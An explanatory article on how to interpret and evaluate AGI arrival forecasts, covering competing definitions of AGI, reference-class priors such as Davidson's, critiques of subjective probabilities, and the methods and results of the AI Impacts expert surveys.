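# How to evaluate probability estimates of AGI arrival given by experts and company leaders

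## What an estimate of AGI arrival claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, unlike a program that does one job, such as playing chess. According to *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technology, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists in 2001. Researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies publish estimates of when AGI will arrive, called timelines, and their dates are decades apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, attributes much of that spread to people using the same name for different events. Some of the spread is real disagreement, since people with similar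 training in the same organisation still reach very different dates from the same data.

### Probability and date

The probability that AGI will arrive by a given date is a degree of belief. It cannot be a frequency, like the share of sixes in many throws of a die, because AGI will arrive once or never. A forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 should think $30 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it does and nothing otherwise, ignoring interest and how AGI might change the value of money.

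The probability that AGI will arrive by a given date is one point on a curve. If T is the date of arrival, the curve is the cumulative distribution F(t) = P(T ≤ t), which gives the probability that AGI has arrived by each date t. The curve never falls, and it may level off below 100% because a forecaster can believe that AGI might never arrive. The median date is where F reaches 50%, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are where it reaches 10% and 90%. The most likely year is the one in which F rises the most, and it can be far from the median.

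At the start of 2027, a hypothetical forecaster estimates a median wait of ten years for AGI. Her probability distribution for the wait is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1.

| Point on her curve | Date | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | autumn 2029 | a 10% chance that AGI has arrived |
| Most likely single year | 2030 | about 6.5% for this year alone, more than for any other |
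| Median | end of 2036 | as likely before as after |
| 90th percentile | start of 2063 | a 10% chance of a longer wait, or of none ending at all |

She can tell one newspaper "2030" and another "2036" without changing her mind. She also thinks there is an 82% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2030.

### The five parts of an estimate

To be checkable, an estimate needs an event, a date, a probability, the conditions under which it holds, and someone to decide whether the event has happened. A remark in an interview may include only the event and the date, and even the date can be ambiguous, since "by 2030" could mean the first day of that year or the last.

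The conditions attached to an estimate are easy to overlook because they tend to be in the small print. AI Impacts told the 2,778 AI researchers polled for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents had to decide for themselves whether a deliberate slowdown by governments would count as such a disruption, and that choice affects the probability they give. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 if nobody deliberately slows AI down and a 20% chance if somebody does, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 25%. Her overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. She could honestly answer 60% if she takes the question to assume no deliberate slowdown, or 50% if she doesn't.

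OpenAI had to settle in a contract who decides whether AGI has arrived. For years, its agreement with Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording changed. Under 2023 terms that the press reported a year later, AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Since April 2026 OpenAI's payments have been "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", in Microsoft's wording, which Willison reads as the end of the clause. A 2024 forecast of AGI "under the Microsoft contract" was therefore a forecast of when OpenAI's systems could generate that much profit, and it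 will probably never be settled.

### Definitions of the event

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The definition doesn't specify which humans, or whether "most" is measured in tasks, hours or wages.

AI Impacts asked its respondents about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The median dates for the two were 69 years apart, even though the definitions sound nearly alike. The section on surveys discusses this discrepancy. The term HLMI also has more than one meaning. Sarma and colleagues also cite an older definition, from the philosophers Vincent Müller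 and Nick Bostrom, which only requires machines to carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead. The full definition, which he repeated in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, has six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.
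- It can use every interface open to a person who works remotely, with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It carries out tasks of hours, days or weeks on its own.
- It has no body, but can control tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developer has enough computing power to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together.

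The fifth property depends on the supply of chips as much as on the quality of the model, so a highly capable system that was too expensive to copy would not qualify.

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with levels. A "Competent" AGI performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks; "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. "Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults fluent in English. They place most earlier definitions of AGI at Competent and OpenAI's at Exceptional. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean the Competent level.

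*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact test, using a well-educated adult as the standard. It divides cognition into ten domains, based on a theory of human abilities from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. Each domain is worth 10%, and they include reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage. AGI means a score of 100%. By this grading, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The paper acknowledges that other weightings would be reasonable, so the totals are less reliable than the scores for individual domains.

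Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, not by a test of ability. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described it as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. According to Sarma and colleagues, modellers often interpret this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

| Term | Source | Standard of comparison | Breadth |
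|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | OpenAI | humans, not further specified | most economically valuable work |
| HLMI | AI Impacts | human workers, on quality and cost | every task |
| FAOL | AI Impacts | human workers, on quality and cost | every occupation |
| Powerful AI | Amodei | Nobel Prize winners and the most capable humans | most relevant fields, and all remote work |
| Competent AGI | Morris and colleagues | the median adult who has the skill | most cognitive tasks |
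| AGI | Hendrycks and colleagues | a well-educated adult | all ten cognitive domains |
| Transformative AI | Karnofsky | the agricultural and industrial revolutions | economy and society |

These definitions do not fall in a single order of difficulty. A system could be powerful AI in Amodei's sense but fall short of HLMI because robots cannot yet repair pipes more cheaply than plumbers. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical skill from AGI and use a separate term, Replacement AI, for systems that make human labour obsolete, including physical work.

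### Capability, deployment and transformation

Some of these definitions describe what a machine can do, and others describe its effects on the world, which may come years later. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability begins when a system first has the required ability, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment follows when widely used products and workflows include that ability. Transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets or national security are large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

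People disagree about how long the gaps will last. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable system might help speed its own adoption. Amodei expects a gap. *Machines of Loving Grace*, the October 2024 essay in which he introduced the term "powerful AI", describes what might follow in the five to ten years after it arrives.

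Most definitions of AGI belong to the first stage. Morris and colleagues deliberately put their definition there, because a test that required deployment would also measure laws, customs and safety rules. Transformative AI belongs to the third stage. OpenAI's charter definition is hard to place, since a system might be able to outperform people at most work for years before any employer let it do so.

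### One sentence, three forecasts

Suppose the head of an AI company says in December 2026: "AGI is about three years away." Fixing the date at 31 December 2029 still leaves several events that the speaker might mean. Here are three that somebody could check:

- **Capability.** At least one AI system, released or not, equals the median skilled adult on 90% of a set of cognitive tasks. Outside examiners choose the tasks beforehand and publish the result.
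- **Deployment.** Systems that pass that examination do more than half of the computer work that Americans did for pay in 2026, weighted by wages, according to a national labour survey.
- **Transformation.** The deployment forecast has come true, and world output has grown by 30% within one calendar year, roughly ten times its usual pace.

The three forecasts, of capability, deployment and transformation, are unconditional, so a war or a ban that delays AGI past the deadline counts as a miss. Each stage includes the one before it, so its probability can't be higher. How much lower it should be depends on the gaps between the stages. Suppose a listener takes "about three years" as a median and so gives capability a 50% chance within that period. If the capability arrives late in the period, employers have only months to adopt it. A listener who expects adoption to go as it did with electricity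 might give deployment a 10% chance if the capability comes in time, and transformation a 10% chance if deployment does too. The three probabilities are then 50%, 5% and 0.5%. Someone who expects AI to speed its own adoption might put those two steps at 40% and 25%, which gives 50%, 20% and 5%. These figures are invented, but any set in which the third came close to the first would be hard to defend.

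The 50% is open to question too. The forecaster with the lognormal curve could also loosely say "about three years" because her most likely year is 2030, even though she gives AGI an 11% chance of arriving by the end of 2029.

### The objection from uneven abilities

AI systems improve unevenly. A model may outdo specialists at one task and fail at another that most people find easy, a pattern researchers call jagged. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that, partly for this reason, no particular threshold should be called AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and changed world politics at once. They expect that AGI's arrival will not be observable and that its effects will not be sudden.

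They find a flaw in every way of defining AGI. A definition by impact, such as OpenAI's, describes the state of the world, so no laboratory can test whether a system meets it. Whether a machine could outperform medical researchers, for instance, depends partly on whether people let it run trials on patients. Definitions by inner workings, such as whether a system truly understands, depend on things that are hard to observe. Definitions by test score encourage developers to build for the test. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, had reached a similar view that March, arguing that abilities will not appear simultaneously, so there is "no clear finish line". They would have governments watch three dangerous abilities instead, in cyberattack, virology and autonomous AI research.

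Yet seven months later Hendrycks was the lead author of the ten-domain definition, which can accommodate unevenness. If AGI requires reaching the standard in every domain, it arrives when AI reaches the last one, at T = max(T₁, …, T₁₀), where T₁ to T₁₀ are the dates for each domain. That date is well defined however far apart the ten are. A system with uneven abilities does not yet qualify. GPT-5, for example, had full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims that AGI has arrived, applies the same rule and does not count the systems of 2025 as AGI. *From AGI to ASI* points out that, under this rule, the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks.

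The reply makes the answer very sensitive to the pass mark. If each of the ten domains has a 90% chance of reaching the standard by some date, independently of the rest, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If one failure is allowed, the chance rises to 74%. Real abilities are surely correlated, which narrows the difference, but requiring all ten domains still gives a different forecast from requiring nearly all of them. Morris and colleagues expect the right pass mark to be very high, though probably below 100%, and leave the exact share as an open question.

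The concept of AGI is therefore coherent, at least once someone sets the pass mark. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about significance still holds, because AI may have large effects well before its last ability reaches that mark. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this when they say that AI capable of engineering a pandemic or attacking power grids could arrive before or after AGI. A government worried about power grids needs a forecast of when AI will be able to attack them, for which a date for AGI is a poor substitute.

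## What can ground a probability for an unprecedented event

A forecaster who has defined AGI still needs a reason to say 50% rather than 5%. Someone predicting rain can look up how often it rained on similar days, but AGI has never arrived, so there is no such record.

The same difficulty arises with human extinction caused by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past frequencies, a reliable theory of how the event comes about, or personal judgement. They think that neither frequencies nor theory support estimates of extinction risk, and that judgement alone is too weak a basis for public policy.

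### Frequencies, theory and judgement

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have accidents. Those drivers are the reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. There is never one correct class, but the choice makes little difference for car accidents and more for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have proposed the industrial revolution and the extinctions of animal species as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither helps us predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

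Theory can help ground a probability when there are no past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid strike large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how big an impact would have to be to ruin global agriculture. No comparable theory describes technological progress or how governments will respond to it.

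The only remaining basis for a probability is judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of human extinction from AI before 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median among superforecasters, generalists with strong records on past questions, was 0.38%.

A good forecasting record does not show whose judgement to trust on such a rare event. Narayanan and Kapoor consider two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast. One reports it exactly, and the other never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million risks. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that being 95% sure of telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

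### How far the argument applies to AGI dates

The problem with rare events mostly disappears for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because probabilities such as "50% by 2035" are not tiny. It takes only a few dozen questions to detect a forecaster who habitually says 50% when 20% would be right. There are also measurable milestones on the way to AGI, such as test scores and the length of the software projects AI can finish unaided. Narayanan and Kapoor think such milestones can be forecast, and they accept that success in predicting some is evidence of skill at predicting others.

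But there are few results to judge by so far, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A forecaster might also predict test scores well and still misjudge how far a high score is from AGI. In 2024, more than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus collectively gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, though the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they consider weak evidence of whether AI will replace workers. The forecasters may have had good grounds for 96% on the exams, but using that figure as a probability of AGI would require a further argument.

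People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to go into AI research, where colleagues reinforce the belief. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as a reason why experts might overestimate extinction risk. It is at least as good a reason to suspect that experts' dates for AGI are too early.

Their standard of justification is strict because they have coercive policies in mind, such as restricting the release of AI models. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to companies using forecasts privately, and they apply a looser standard to forecasts that only lead a government to prepare for economic disruption.

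### The defence of subjective probabilities

Scott Alexander defends assigning probabilities to one-off events in his Astral Codex Ten blog essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the essay and largely agree with it, since their complaint is that these particular estimates are unreliable.

Alexander's simplest argument for giving a number is that a word like "unlikely" is less useful. It could mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency planning a mission to Mars might act differently on each. He also denies that giving a precise number implies precise knowledge. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that you know is biased without knowing which way. The number describes how likely each outcome is, and a listener can ask how much evidence supports it.

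Alexander's other main argument is that such probabilities are useful in practice. When Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, gives events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen. An oil trader who relied on the team's numbers would do better in the long run than one who consistently added five points to them. If a number works in every way like the chance of an event, he sees no reason to call it anything else.

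This is a good argument for stating beliefs about AGI as probabilities, but it doesn't show that any particular probability is right. Samotsvety earned its reputation on questions whose outcomes became known. Alexander also compares an expert's probability of an AI catastrophe with climatologists' belief in global warming, since the listener can look up the reasons for both. The comparison makes AI forecasts seem better supported than they are, because climatologists' reasons include long series of measurements.

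A probability can't be based on ignorance either. Alexander says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%, though he adds that nobody is that ignorant. The rule fails for dates, because a person who knew nothing would have to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and therefore no chance of arriving in between.

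### Davidson's use of reference classes

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report written for Open Philanthropy, tries to derive a starting probability for AGI from limited information. It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and was told each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He asks what probability that person should give to AGI by a certain date.

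The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event that has not yet happened. Suppose that every year has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of this chance are initially equally likely. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(n + 2). The rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within the first ten. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. The assumption that all values are equally likely is therefore far too optimistic about research, even though it appears neutral.

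Davidson replaces the 50% with a smaller chance for the first year, 1/N. In effect, the forecaster starts as if she had already seen one success in N trials. After n real years of failure, she has one success in n + N trials, so she gives the next year a chance of 1/(n + N).

To find the chance over several years, multiply the chances of failure. Next year's is (n + N − 1)/(n + N), the following year's is (n + N)/(n + N + 1), and so on. In the product of m such fractions, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator:

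P(AGI within m years) = 1 − (n + N − 1)/(n + N + m − 1)

At the end of 2026, n is 70. For the ten years to the end of 2036, N = 300 gives 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%, and N = 100 gives 1 − 169/179, or about 5.6%. Davidson counted from the end of 2020, with n = 64 and m = 16, and got 4.2% and 8.9% respectively by the same date.

Everything now depends on N, which Davidson estimates from four reference classes.

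| Reference class | Chance of AGI in the first year | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; 1/300 if conservative, 1/50 if optimistic | most informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
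| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative, though with the best data |

The first row draws on 11 successful projects with a median completion time of 75 years, and Davidson tries to correct for the failed projects the list omits. The second row is a check on the method. If the same reasoning about other ambitious projects implied many world-changing inventions every decade, the probabilities it produces would have to be too high.

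Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, which implies a 25% chance of AGI within the first century of research. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says one could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. So Narayanan and Kapoor's point that the choice of reference class comes down to intuition still holds, though Davidson does show how each choice affects the estimate.

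Seventy years of failure to build AGI are surprisingly weak evidence that it is still far off. With N = 300, they lower the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370, because someone who already expected a long wait learns little from those years. In Davidson's calculations, the failures so far can't by themselves push the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. A lower figure has to come mainly from the belief, held before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

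### The choice of start year and trial

The calculation so far treats each calendar year since 1956 as one trial. Other choices are defensible, and Davidson calculates how they change the probability, as of the end of 2020, that AGI arrives by the end of 2036.

| Start and type of trial | First-year chance 1/300 | First-year chance 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, calendar years | 4.2% | 8.9% |
| 2000, calendar years | 4.8% | 12% |
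| 1650, calendar years | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 5000 BC, calendar years | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| 1956, researcher-years | 7.9% | 13% |
| 1956, compute | 7% to 13% | 11% to 20% |

The argument for starting in 2000 is that computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then, and the argument for 5000 BC is that people have always tried to automate their work. But starting in 5000 BC gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year in the computer age. When Davidson weights the years by the pace of technological progress, the two figures in that row rise to 3.1% and 5.0%.

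The type of trial matters more. Under the researcher-year definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the total work researchers have done on AI. Davidson assumes that this total grows by 11% a year, whereas 4.3% would be typical of research in general. At 11% growth, a calendar year contains about two and a half times as many trials as at 4.3%, so the 64 years of failure count as about 159 typical years and the 16 years to come as about 40. The chance of success is roughly 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. Faster growth increases the number of past failures, which lowers the estimate, but it also increases the number of future trials, which raises it. Here the second effect is larger.

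In the compute version, each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used so far to develop an AI system counts as one trial. The lower figures in the table apply if the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $100 million, and the higher ones apply if it costs $100 billion. Davidson's central estimate for this version is 15%, partly because he gives half the weight to a much later start.

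His overall estimate is a weighted average of these versions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. This gives an 8% probability of AGI by the end of 2036, and he considers anything from 1% to 18% plausible. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate would fall to 4.6%.

### When evidence of progress outweighs the starting point

Davidson's isolated forecaster has no information about what AI systems can do. With N = 300 and calendar years as trials, the probability she assigns to AGI by the end of 2036 fell from 4.2% at the end of 2020 to 2.6% at the end of 2026. It would have fallen by the same amount if AI had made no progress in those six years.

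Progress was rapid. GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain test. Sarma and colleagues cite a December 2025 evaluation in which the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take skilled people nearly five hours. That was above the exponential trend of earlier models.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. The forecaster multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. A chance of 2.6% means odds of 10 to 369. If the progress since 2020 has a likelihood ratio of 3, the chance rises to 7.5%. If the ratio is 20, the chance rises to 35%. If she starts from N = 100 instead, the same ratios give 15% and 54%. Her reading of the evidence can therefore matter more than her starting point.

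People mainly disagree about how large the ratio should be. Someone who thinks AI might well master exams and programming and then stall for decades, perhaps on learning from experience, should choose a low ratio, because rapid progress so far would be likely even if such a stall were coming. Someone who finds such a stall hard to imagine should choose a high ratio. Forecasters who use models based on compute or the length of tasks try to replace this judgement with measured trends.

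Davidson accepts that his method is of little use where people can measure both how much progress they have made and how fast they are making it, as with the number of transistors on a chip. Evidence about AI systems can also lower the estimate. In 2021 he judged that AI was not close to running a company or conducting scientific research, which made AGI within a few years less likely than his formula implied.

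### Criteria for a well-grounded estimate

An estimate of AGI's arrival is well grounded to the extent that it meets six criteria:

- It defines the event clearly enough for somebody else to decide whether it has happened.
- It states the evidence behind the number, and any important evidence left out.
- Other people can rerun the method and get the same answer.
- A sensitivity analysis shows how far the answer moves when each assumption changes.
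- It comes with near-term predictions that could fail.
- The forecaster keeps a public record of revisions, with dates and reasons.

Davidson does well on most of these. His definition leaves some room for argument over "virtually any cognitive task", but he lists what he excluded, tests each input and provides an online tool where readers can enter their own. He also says in advance how the estimate should change if AGI fails to arrive. But he makes no near-term prediction that could fail, because his formula gives each year a small chance of AGI, so another year without it is always the expected result.

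Sarma and colleagues suggest signs that would count against long timelines, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. A forecaster can turn either sign into a test by stating the probability that it will appear by a given date.

A bare expert judgement, such as "50% by 2032", meets none of the criteria until the expert says what event she means. Without building a model, she can then also give her reasons, predict what AI will do next year and publish each change of mind. Nobody else can rerun her intuition, so the closest she can come to a sensitivity analysis is answering conditional questions, such as what her probability would be if spending on chips stopped growing. Her predictions for the next year or two are especially valuable because outsiders can't inspect how she reached the number.

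## How expert surveys produce their dates

A survey collects bare judgements of this kind from many experts and merges them into one curve. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an early example, in which the median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The survey used its own, less demanding definition of the term.

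Katja Grace of AI Impacts has since led four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She notes in AI Impacts' methods *FAQ* that the paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. AI Impacts kept nearly all the questions identical through 2023, which makes those rounds easier to compare. The widely quoted figure of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 comes from the 2023 round.

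### From invitation to answers

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected about 21,800 names of people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and found 18,459 working email addresses. The invitation was vague about the subject so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be more likely than others to accept. In a pilot, the team offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50. By late October 2023, 2,778 people had responded, a rate of 15%.

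No respondent saw every question. The survey software assigned topics at random, so that 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 gave dates for FAOL. It also assigned each person one of two ways of answering:

- **Fixed probabilities.** In how many years will the chance be 10%, 50% and 90%?
- **Fixed years.** How likely is the milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years? (For HLMI the last figure was 40, a slip in an earlier round that the team kept for consistency.)

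Either way, each respondent supplies three points on her own curve F(t).

The team removed the answers of 196 people who said an event was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. If somebody wrote "2033" instead of a number of years, the team subtracted 2023. It replaced "never" with 100 million years and found that the exact number made no difference to the results.

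### From three points to a headline date

To get a full curve from three points, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Gamma distributions describe waiting times and have a density proportional to t^(k−1)e^(−t/θ), where k sets the shape and θ the scale. With only these two numbers to adjust, the curve usually can't pass through all three points, so they chose the one that minimised the squared differences between its probabilities and the respondent's.

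The misfit can be large. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. The best-fitting gamma curve gives about 14%, 46% and 95% at those times, and it reaches 90% after roughly 75 years instead of 100.

The team then averaged the respondents' fitted curves year by year, F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t))/n, giving equal weight to the two ways of answering. The headline date is the year in which F̄ reaches 50%. It is neither the average of the respondents' medians nor the year by which half of them expect HLMI.

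Take two respondents who answer at the end of 2026. One has a median at the end of 2030, a wait of 4 years, and the other at the end of 2090, a wait of 64 years. Give both the simplest gamma curve, with k = 1. The chance that AGI has still not arrived then halves every 4 years for the first respondent and every 64 years for the second. The averaged curve is

F̄(t) = 1 − ½(2^(−t/4) + 2^(−t/64))

and it reaches 50% when the two terms in the bracket add up to 1. That happens after about 12.1 years, in early 2039. The average of the two medians is 2060. In early 2039 the first respondent is 88% sure that AGI has arrived and the second is 12% sure, which averages to 50%.

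The answer depends on how confident each of them is, which their medians don't measure. If the first were certain that AGI would arrive between 2029 and 2031, and the second that it would arrive between 2085 and 2095, the averaged curve would stay at 50% from 2031 to 2085, so any year in that period would be a median. Now suppose the first keeps her median of 2030 but thinks there is a 40% chance of no AGI this century, while the second still rules out anything before 2085. The median of the averaged curve then falls after 2085. The averaged curve's median always lies between the two individual medians, but it can be close to either.

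### The dates in each round

| Round | HLMI, 50% chance by | FAOL, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | more than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, but the wait until that date fell from 45 years to 38. (AI Impacts first published 2059 for the 2022 round, then revised it to 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning.) In the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the wait fell to 24 years. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037.

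A change in the sample probably doesn't explain the drop. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues included in 2023, but the 2023 respondents from those two had much the same opinions as the rest.

The drop is harder to reconcile with the answers about specific tasks. Respondents in both rounds estimated when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. On average those dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of them moved later. This is partly because respondents expected most tasks within ten years, which left less room for change. Even so, the HLMI date, which covers every task at once, moved 13 years earlier while the dates for particular tasks changed little on average. This suggests that respondents based their HLMI answers more on a general impression of the field than on a list of remaining obstacles.

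When Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026, the latest results from a large expert survey were still those from 2023, although a fourth round had taken place in December 2024 with more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a result from the fourth round: a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The 2023 respondents had given a date of about 2050 for a similar milestone. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI, to one of the Millennium problems.

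### Asking for a year or for a probability

In 2023, respondents asked to name a year for each probability put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Respondents were randomly assigned to one version, so the 17-year difference comes from the form of the question. It is larger than the widely discussed 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. That shift is still real, because both rounds used the two forms in the same way, and even the later of the two 2023 answers was earlier than the combined figure for 2022.

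Earlier rounds had the same pattern, and Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question gives more accurate answers. A respondent asked for the probability of AGI within 40 years may take the list of years as a hint that 40 years is a reasonable wait. Someone asked for the year when the chance reaches 90% may feel pushed to assume that AGI is certain to come, even though respondents could write "never".

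Wording can matter even more for very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others on existential risk from AI. College graduates who first saw example odds of rare events gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than graduates who didn't. AI researchers have more quantitative training and may be less suggestible, but we shouldn't assume they are immune.

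### Why full automation comes 69 years later

By the written definitions, full automation of labour (FAOL) should not come long after HLMI, because machines that can do every task can do all the tasks that make up any occupation. A coherent forecaster who sees an occupation as a bundle of tasks should therefore consider FAOL at least as likely as HLMI by any given date. Yet in all three rounds, the average forecasts put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI.

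Taken literally, the 2023 figures imply an odd future. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people to go unused for several generations, including two in which AI is already doing the AI research.

Probably few of them do. The HLMI and FAOL questions went to separate random groups, so the gap doesn't show that any individual holds contradictory beliefs. It shows that similar groups of experts give very different dates for what looks like the same event. Grace and colleagues list several differences that might be responsible:

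- Only the HLMI question came with the instruction to assume no major disruption to science.
- The FAOL group first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation likely to be among the last to go.
- "Occupation" may bring physical work to mind more than "task" does.
- Respondents may have dated the adoption of machines, although both questions told them to "think feasibility, not adoption".

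The first difference can't easily explain the whole gap. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski calculates that, by the original method, the averaged FAOL curve reaches only 20% in 2051. By then the HLMI curve is above 50%. If the two groups agreed about a world without disruption, the FAOL group would have to see at least a 60% chance of a disruption that prevents full automation by 2051. Some researchers may believe that, but it seems too high for the average one.

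Misreading is more plausible, because specialists do it too. Sarma and colleagues describe the FAOL estimate as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, but the question excludes deployment. If they could misread it while writing a long report on AGI forecasts, so could a researcher clicking through a questionnaire.

The questions about occupations that come before the FAOL question may matter as much. FAOL arrives only when the last occupation becomes automatable, and respondents had just been asked to think of a job that would be among the last. (The largest group of answers, 91, fell under computing and mathematics, close to the respondents' own work.) HLMI also depends on the hardest task, but its question doesn't prompt respondents to think about which task that is, so they may picture a typical task and date that instead. If so, the later FAOL dates rest on more thought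 about what "all" means, and the earlier HLMI dates are too optimistic for HLMI as defined.

The gap is therefore more likely to come from how people read and approach the questions than from a real difference between the two events. It doesn't show whether 2047 or 2116 is the better estimate. AI Impacts could learn more by giving both questions the same introduction and asking some of the FAOL group their question without the list of occupations.

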